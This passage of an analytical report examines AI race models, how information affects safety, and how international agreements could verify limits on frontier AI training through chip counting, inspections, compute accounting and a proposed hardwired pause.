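| Its own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), or (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Every capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *e* |

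### Why the most dangerous case changes

In a race between two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, more information raises the risk of disaster. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety level is half of that, which leaves a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If each also knows its rival's capability, the chance is 42 per cent.

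Now let the rivals be on better terms and let ability matter less, with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability divides it by 1.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so its safety averages 22 per cent. With full knowledge, the leader divides its advantage by 0.5. The advantage averages 1/6, so safety averages 33 per cent, and public information is now the safer of the two:

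| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, a winner takes risks only if its capability is low, and a team with low capability wins only if every other team's is lower still. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Two strong teams can be close as easily as two weak ones, so this danger shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Private knowledge is therefore safer when µ is large.

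When µ is small, every team has low capability and that protection disappears. Lower enmity then favours public knowledge. In a two-team race, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety for any given advantage, but it makes a team that knows only its own capability just a third safer.

Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now routinely predict a model's performance from its training compute, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share their knowledge where enmity is low and ability matters little, and to keep it private where enmity is high or ability matters a lot. They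 concede that secrecy may hinder trust and agreements.

The column for five teams shows that adding three teams raises the risk at every level of knowledge and nearly eliminates the difference between private and public knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

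### Races that luck can decide

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is unrealistic for a new technology, because a weaker team may happen on the right idea first. They keep the rest of the model, with two states as the competitors, and give a state whose score is ahead by *d* a 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)) chance of winning. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. When *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as *m* approaches infinity, the model approaches the original.

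Suppose two states have equal scores and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. At *m* = 100 its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to almost 100. At *m* = 6 it rises to 65 per cent, and at *m* = 1 only to 52.5 per cent. In each case a disaster becomes 10 percentage points more likely if that state wins, and few governments would accept that for a 2.5-point gain in their chance of winning.

Public knowledge leads states to compete less when they are far apart and to cut corners when they are close. As luck plays a larger part, close rivals soon become careful again, because a small lead does little to improve the chance of winning. Under private knowledge, the pressure to cut corners comes largely from states that suspect they are behind, and it fades more slowly as luck grows. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and private knowledge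 is safer above it. The advantage of private knowledge may be small at those values, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe the extreme where luck plays no part, give a 49.5 per cent risk of disaster for both.

*m* is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, or when the technology is an improved version of an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take to build.

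For AI, the evidence on decisiveness is mixed. Frontier models are mostly larger or better-trained versions of earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness, but the lead has changed hands often enough to show that a small advantage guarantees little. The advice that follows from the race model, to be open early and private late, is also hard to apply. Somebody would have to recognise when to switch, and rivals who already knew they were close would still know it afterwards.

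Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States raced to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the gap between nuclear powers and other states is large and public, and most of the others do not try to close it. The Americans learned from Sputnik that a close rival was ahead, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race.

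These cases fit the model but do not test it, since the researchers picked them as illustrations. The space race put few people at risk besides the crews. States that gave up nuclear weapons also had other reasons, including the threat of sanctions. The missile race involved a lie as well as a lack of information, and the model does not allow for lies.

### Whether laggards give up

The benefit of public knowledge depends largely on competitors giving up when they are far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were instead more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered a chance to catch up. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. No lives were at stake, so they may have taken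 more risks than a government would. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that competitors will become more cautious when they learn they are behind.

How a laggard reacts may depend on how much it hates losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard deploys a risky technology only after catching up with the leader, provided that it is fairly weak or that the two sides are no more than moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a wide gap reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. If so, proof of a large American lead might prompt a friendly country to stop competing and a hostile one to take greater risks.

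A state that loses the race can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety level in the overall risk, the risk rises at every level of knowledge. Each state then bears more of the danger its rival creates and benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

### Races in which firms can respond

In all these contests except the experiment and the work by Stafford and colleagues, each competitor chooses its safety level once. Real companies can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. A company can therefore also use information about its rival to make its own restraint depend on the rival's.

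*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop, and cannot restart. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and risking disaster. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

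Faster detection does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race to disaster. If it is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped a better choice than stopping unconditionally. When both firms wait, neither stops early. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

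Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms that can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because new models stay internal until their release. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether both firms will keep level with safety despite this delay.

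Openness affects whether firms hold back only when the danger of running ahead, expressed as a constant rate of disaster per unit of time, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) but less than (1 − *g*)α. Below that range, firms will not hold back however open they are, and above it they can hold back however long a rival takes to react. Within the range, a firm that races secretly for a time *L* before its rival reacts builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If safety advances at half of top speed, six months of secret racing yields a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. Restraint lasts only if the rival reacts too soon for such a lead to be worth the danger.

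One of the paper's illustrations sets α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, so openness matters when the danger is between 0.5 and 1. With a constant danger of 0.6, the longest delay under which the firms can hold back is about 0.09 units of time. At 0.9 it is about 0.61, so firms that are more afraid of a disaster can hold back even if they learn of each other's progress later.

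This supports openness about internal models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. But even with a very short delay, racing is still an equilibrium too, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Rivalry is also only part of the reason developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience for profit, the danger that falls on others, and the contest itself. Better information about rivals mainly affects the contest.

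### Kreps's case for a faster race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how close anyone is. Her argument in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that arms to defend itself frightens others, who cannot tell defence from attack and arm in turn. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because its progress is in code and data, which outsiders cannot count as they count missiles. She concludes that moving faster, and visibly, could be safer than prolonging the uncertainty, which gives governments more chances to misjudge each other.

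She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If several governments used similar simulations, they would at least agree on the likely consequences. She admits that these systems could make errors and that governments might trust them too much.

Kreps assumes moderate transparency throughout, such as published test results and visible amounts of computing power. Most of the clarity she hopes for comes from this assumption, and a slow race with the same transparency would provide it too. A faster race adds a shorter period of danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic misjudgement is 4 per cent a year. The total chance is then 56 per cent over 20 years and 34 per cent over 10. But if hurrying doubles the yearly chance to 8 per cent, the total over 10 years is 57 per cent, about the same as in the slower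 20-year race.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that rushing does increase the danger. He writes that companies had sometimes tested a model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

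The two also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it would gain little. It is also unclear whether AGI's arrival would end the uncertainty, since there is no agreed test for it and rivals would keep improving their systems in private. Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty. But both superpowers had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and better intelligence corrected the Americans' mistake about Soviet missiles.

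### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own. One reason is that neither their model nor that of Armstrong and colleagues includes treaties, which could change the result a great deal. In the race with public knowledge, enmity of 0.5 and a leader whose advantage is 0.3, the leader's safety level without an agreement is 0.6, so there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The race is then worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the runner-up. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, but both would be better off, because the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up.

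The runner-up could do better still by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7. It would then win, and winning would be worth almost 0.7 to it. The treaty therefore needs inspectors who can measure safety. Both sides already know each other's capabilities in this example, and that doesn't prevent cheating. In both models, there are no inspectors and teams cannot observe each other's precautions. A team can only work out what a rational rival would do.

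Real competitors can also lie about their capabilities. In the model with public knowledge, a leader would gain by exaggerating its advantage, because discouraging the runner-up lets it win while sacrificing less safety. A company that wants investment has a similar reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration can backfire badly, as it did when Khrushchev's boast, which he meant to intimidate the Americans, made them build missiles faster. If competitors expect lies, publishing a claim does not make it public knowledge in the sense these models require, because rivals also have to believe it.

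## Detecting a hidden AI project

A ban on AGI research would achieve little if inspectors discovered a forbidden project only after it had succeeded. McGinnis and Miller thought late discovery likely, because a state could hide AGI research more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, whereas AGI seemed to require only clever programmers and ordinary computers.

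That was a reasonable view when nobody knew what kind of program would lead to AGI. Since then, much of the progress has come from training larger models on more chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Including its share of the cooling and networking equipment, a current AI chip draws one to two kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a small city. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can check, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes into training.

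McGinnis and Miller are still right about ideas, since no satellite can detect a better algorithm. But whether a state could hide an AGI project now depends mostly on how many chips the project would need, and better algorithms reduce that number.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

Inspectors have to find a violation early enough for other governments to respond. *AI Breakout Time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its precedent. "Breakout time" was how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the deal. The negotiators wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. For AI, breakout time is how long a state needs to train a forbidden model. A rule protects the other parties only if detection and response together take less time than the breakout.

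Suppose an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and is in use 40 per cent of the time, does 4 × 10^14 a second on average. Ten thousand of these chips would need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to finish the run, and a hundred thousand would need about five months.

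A smaller project is harder to detect, but inspectors have longer to find it. If they visited every site twice a year, they would make about eight visits to each site during the run on 10,000 chips. Even if each visit had only a 50% chance of detecting the run, they would miss it less than once in 200 cases. The run on 100,000 chips, however, could start just after one visit and finish before the next.

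Better methods take away this advantage. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. With a threefold gain, a state that wanted the same model could wait and then train it much faster:

| Start of training | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
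|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 5 months | 40,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 16 months | 7 weeks | 13,000 |
| After two years | 5.6 × 10^25 | 5 months | 16 days | 4,400 |
| After three years | 1.9 × 10^25 | 8 weeks | 5 days | 1,500 |

The later runs would also be legal if the limit stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year and inspect ever smaller sites. A ban on research into better methods would slow the decline, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on training.

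Hardware overhang has a similar effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop training more capable models but keep buying chips, doubling their computing power every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six. Monitoring must become more intensive as this warning time shrinks, and in Gan's example its cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving that cost keeps the agreement worthwhile for about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is not worthwhile from the start.

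The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, and Gan borrows some of its figures. He describes his numbers as illustrative, so the 19 months is not a forecast. But the deadline exists only because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which is another reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors could search for forbidden AI projects by looking for data centres or for the chips inside them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends concentrating on the chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at linking several small ones to do the work of a large one. Chips, however, pass through a narrow supply chain where governments can count them.

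Inspectors could start counting the chips at each declared site immediately if governments let them in. They would also install cameras to make sure no chips left. A less intrusive method is to locate each chip remotely. Servers around the world send the chip a message, and it signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the location further without revealing the exact address. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method.

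Satellite images and electricity records can supplement a count of chips. A site with 100,000 chips needs a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment, but a site with 10,000 might need 10 to 20 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Satellite images also do not show what the computers inside are doing.

American export controls show how hard it is to track chips without inspections. In November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*, the nonprofit Unemployment Labs reported that four Chinese companies had trained six recent open-weight models at least partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China. Its researchers examined the models' published parameters for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, because those numbers depend on the type of chip. They tested the method on 24 models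 whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. They estimated that two of the Chinese models each took thousands of Blackwell chips two to three months to train.

This does not prove that anyone smuggled chips into China. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that many Chinese developers rented computing power in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Washington did not say until November that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts to Chinese clients. A perfect system for locating chips would have shown that the rented chips were in Malaysia, for example, but not who was using them. The researchers also found the evidence only after the models were released, and only because the companies had published the parameters. A covert project would not publish anything. A treaty could do better by sending inspectors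 to the data centres, which the export controls did not do.

### Checking what known chips are doing

A data centre can run an approved model for customers one week and train a forbidden one the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. The RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own. The table lists them after three simpler methods.

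| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Sites that nobody declared | Usable now, with access |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that have moved | The identity of the user, and chips whose keys someone has extracted | Needs more secure chips |
| Satellite images and power records | Large new sites | Small sites and the purpose of the work | Usable now as a supplement |
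| Security features built into chips | Code or models that differ from those declared | Activity on insecure or compromised chips | Some versions are common, but not yet secure enough |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Work on chips without the device | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computation than the owner declared | Forbidden work disguised as something else | Needs research and trusted computers |
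| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Projects with few or loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Well-kept secrets | In use now |

Security features built into chips could give inspectors the most complete view. A chip can be designed to start only if its software carries an approved signature, and to keep a protected record of what it has run. But the inspecting government has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the other country, and owners may have to replace insecure chips. Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine them before attaching them to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one such device in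 less than two years.

Sensors are useful for what these researchers call compute accounting. The owner of a data centre declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs chosen at random. If a tenth of the records were false, fifty random checks would miss all the false ones only about once in 200 attempts. Power meters show roughly how much work the chips did, and the inspectors compare this with the declared total. The reruns require a computer that neither side can use to steal the other's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

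Small gaps in the accounts can add up. With the chips in the first example, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If its operator accounted for 90 per cent of them, completing the run with the unexplained 10 per cent would take 40 years. A state that owned 200 such sites and could combine their unexplained chip-hours efficiently would need about ten weeks. Inspectors therefore have to judge the total for a whole country, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

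Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips makes it harder to combine sites to train a model. During training, groups of chips have to repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters, one full exchange might be 400 gigabytes, which takes almost an hour over a connection of one gigabit a second. A run with 100,000 exchanges would take ten years. The same connection can carry millions of words a second, so customers could still use a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

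These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a state from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and training a model there. Running an existing model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant group of chips to be confident that nobody was using AI for forbidden research.

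Baker and colleagues had a plausible answer to each difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of their methods would take years of research, and Fithian said in 2026 that the tools still needed some time to become solid. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that do not trust the monitoring could require full visibility of what every chip is doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Switching them off requires no new technology, but it ends the income from running existing models.

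### Inspectors, informants and the Soviet example

People can report things that no sensor measures, such as a manager's order to keep two sets of records. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of 500 employees has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 92 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent if there are only 20 employees.

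The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that even these figures may be optimistic. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a country that suspects a breach can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From about 1974, Biopreparat hid much of the Soviet work in institutes that also did legitimate pharmaceutical research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

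Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that it had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. If it employed half that number on average over the roughly 15 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one decisive defection in about 225,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 500 employees would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being exposed by a defector each year.

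Biopreparat staff had no safe way to report the programme and risked severe punishment, so the rate of reporting should be higher where a treaty protects informants. But a state that intended to cheat would choose its staff carefully and watch them, which is a reason to want other evidence as well. Here AI differs from biology, because advanced AI chips come from a few factories, whereas many countries can build a fermenter, and one that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax.

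Inspectors inside the laboratories could make up for some of the weaknesses of both monitoring devices and informants. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies in both countries. They could go almost anywhere and read internal messages, work records and code, but could not change anything. The proposal relies on monitoring systems that the companies already operate, so it could start without new hardware. Inspectors could also check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research by themselves, which a power meter cannot distinguish from other work.

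Inspectors are the most widely accepted part of these schemes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification mechanisms built into chips. Whole-Lab Inspection would provide strong evidence about what a company is doing but would not detect a separate laboratory that the government had kept secret.

### The hardwired pause

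In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to watch. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The pause might last ten years, and people could keep using existing AI. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus, and three co-authors wrote about it in Mint.

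Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, so an inference-only chip can restrict the operations that training uses to change them. Even a large number of these chips could not train a frontier model efficiently. Designers could also make the chips run only approved models. In the strictest design, the factory builds one model's parameters into the circuits, and the chip can never run a different one. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because models soon go out of date. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

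The plan has four main steps:

1. Governments stop the production of training chips. They can do this because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German company. ASML ships each machine in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.
2. Governments find and register the vast majority of existing training chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to help, since a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will normally want to deduct the cost.
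3. Inspectors verify that the registered chips are not training new frontier models.
4. Owners replace these chips as the new ones become available. Some training chips might remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, open research.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be sure the other has. If either were determined to continue, other countries could slow it by withholding equipment, but Fithian thinks this would be much harder.

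The proposal deals well with the problem Gan describes, because the world's capacity for training would shrink during the pause. Fithian also thinks the scale of cheating required would give inspectors an advantage. To go well beyond current models, a state would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and it would have to pretend they were doing something else.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Suppose a country owns two million training chips and the census finds 98 per cent of them. The missing 40,000 would be enough to complete the first example's training run in a year. The co-authors admit that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census. They add that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly and prevent the owners of approved models from exploiting their monopolies.

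More efficient training methods could also defeat a long pause. If efficiency tripled every year, training a given model would take 59,000 times less computation after ten years, and one chip could do in less than a year what now takes 40,000 chips a full year. Gains would probably be smaller during a pause, because researchers find better methods partly by training models. With gains of 50 per cent a year, the run would still require about 700 chips after ten years. With 20 per cent, it would require about 6,400. How long a pause could last depends on this rate, but nobody knows how far a pause would lower it. Existing models might keep it high, since an approved model that is good at research could look for better training methods while running on inference-only chips.

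The pause is therefore more credible for the first few years than for the whole decade. Even a pause of a few years would need the third step to work from the start, when most chips could still train a model and the verification tools might not be ready.

### False alarms and the talks of 1963

Instruments that rarely miss a violation can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Their instruments raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time at a site that is breaking the rules and 5 per cent of the time at one that isn't. On average, they will produce 0.9 true alarms and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95), or about 8 per cent.

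Using several methods does not automatically solve this problem. If inspectors accuse a site only when two independent instruments of the same quality both raise an alarm, 62 per cent of accusations will be right, but the inspectors will miss a guilty site 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent with one instrument. If they used six instruments and treated any alarm as suspicious, they would hardly ever miss a violation but would suspect about a quarter of innocent sites.

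The harm from a false alarm depends on how a government responds. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a violation in time restarts its own development, so acting on a false alarm would end the pause needlessly. Sending inspectors to the site does much less harm, provided the other country lets them in.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, and by early 1963 they would accept seven. Khrushchev offered three, which he believed American negotiators had told him would be enough, and he suspected that the visits were a cover for spying. That August the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the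 atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty.

In the example of 200 sites, inspectors choosing at random among the sites with alarms would have about a 60 per cent chance of reaching the one in violation in seven visits and about 27 per cent in three, which is the difference at stake in the dispute. If better instruments cut the rate of false alarms from 5 per cent to 1, three visits would give an 80 per cent chance. Research on instruments could therefore make a politically acceptable number of visits sufficient.

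The 1963 test ban treaty is also a precedent for limiting an agreement to what the parties can verify. A similar agreement on AI would limit very large training runs but not small experiments. The drawback is that AI developers would put more effort into work below the limit, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new warheads through underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

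### What verification exposes

Khrushchev had reason to be suspicious, since an inspector who can detect cheating may also learn things unrelated to the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show that one side is complying can also endanger that side's security. Inspections must reveal enough to prevent cheating, but not so much that the parties refuse to sign. Gan notes that his calculation leaves out this security risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The agreements in his model may therefore be harder to reach than his figures suggest.

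Protecting secrets during inspections is harder for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector could count missiles but couldn't steal one, whereas a model's parameters fit on a few portable drives. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese officials would read the code of companies in the other country, so the side with better methods would lose more.

Baker and colleagues hope that technology will let states verify more without exposing more. A protected computer could test a model and report only whether it passed, so inspectors would never see the parameters. But both governments would have to trust that computer completely, and the inspectors could no longer notice something suspicious that the test did not cover. Reliable methods will probably be intrusive for the next few years.

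Verification also affects people outside government. Baker and colleagues warn that it could hinder innovation and concentrate power. For example, if a chip can run only approved software, whoever approves the software has control over everyone who depends on the chip. The researchers suggest requiring several parties to agree to any enforcement action and monitoring only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. With these limits, the burden would fall mainly on a few companies and their staff. Baker and colleagues also note that better lie detectors could make interviews more useful but would be open to abuse.

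Those limits would be hard to keep if dangerous models became cheap to train. The article in Mint concedes that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. If such a computer could one day train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, a government enforcing the ban would have to watch private homes and offices as well as inspect data centres.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described an extreme form of surveillance. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, computers would check the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and officials would review anything suspicious. He put the cost at less than 1 per cent of world output. He was considering what might stop individuals from causing a catastrophe, not proposing to introduce the system immediately, and he recognised that it could help a despotic government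 stay in power. Even if the system watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 each year, officials would have to search 80,000 innocent people a year to find perhaps a handful who had broken the rule.

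## Reading a rival's progress from outside

Counting chips can reveal that a large project exists, but not how capable its models are. Supporters of open research expect published work to show this. They assume that the leading developers publish, that they publish their best work, and that readers can tell what it means.

### What developers disclose

Academics at Stanford and several other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025. Seven companies sent in reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They checked each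 company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, with 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

AI companies' average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100 in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI fell by 14 points in a year, Meta by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37. The researchers had also made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises interpreting the fall with care. But some companies did stop disclosing information.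 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford University (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

The total score is of limited use to a rival, because a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for revealing its training compute. These are the shares of the available points that some of the companies earned in three more relevant areas:

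| Developer | Computing power | Basic facts about the model | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Writer | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 75% | 50% |
| Meta | 22% | 75% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 11% | 75% | 50% |
| Google | 11% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 25% |

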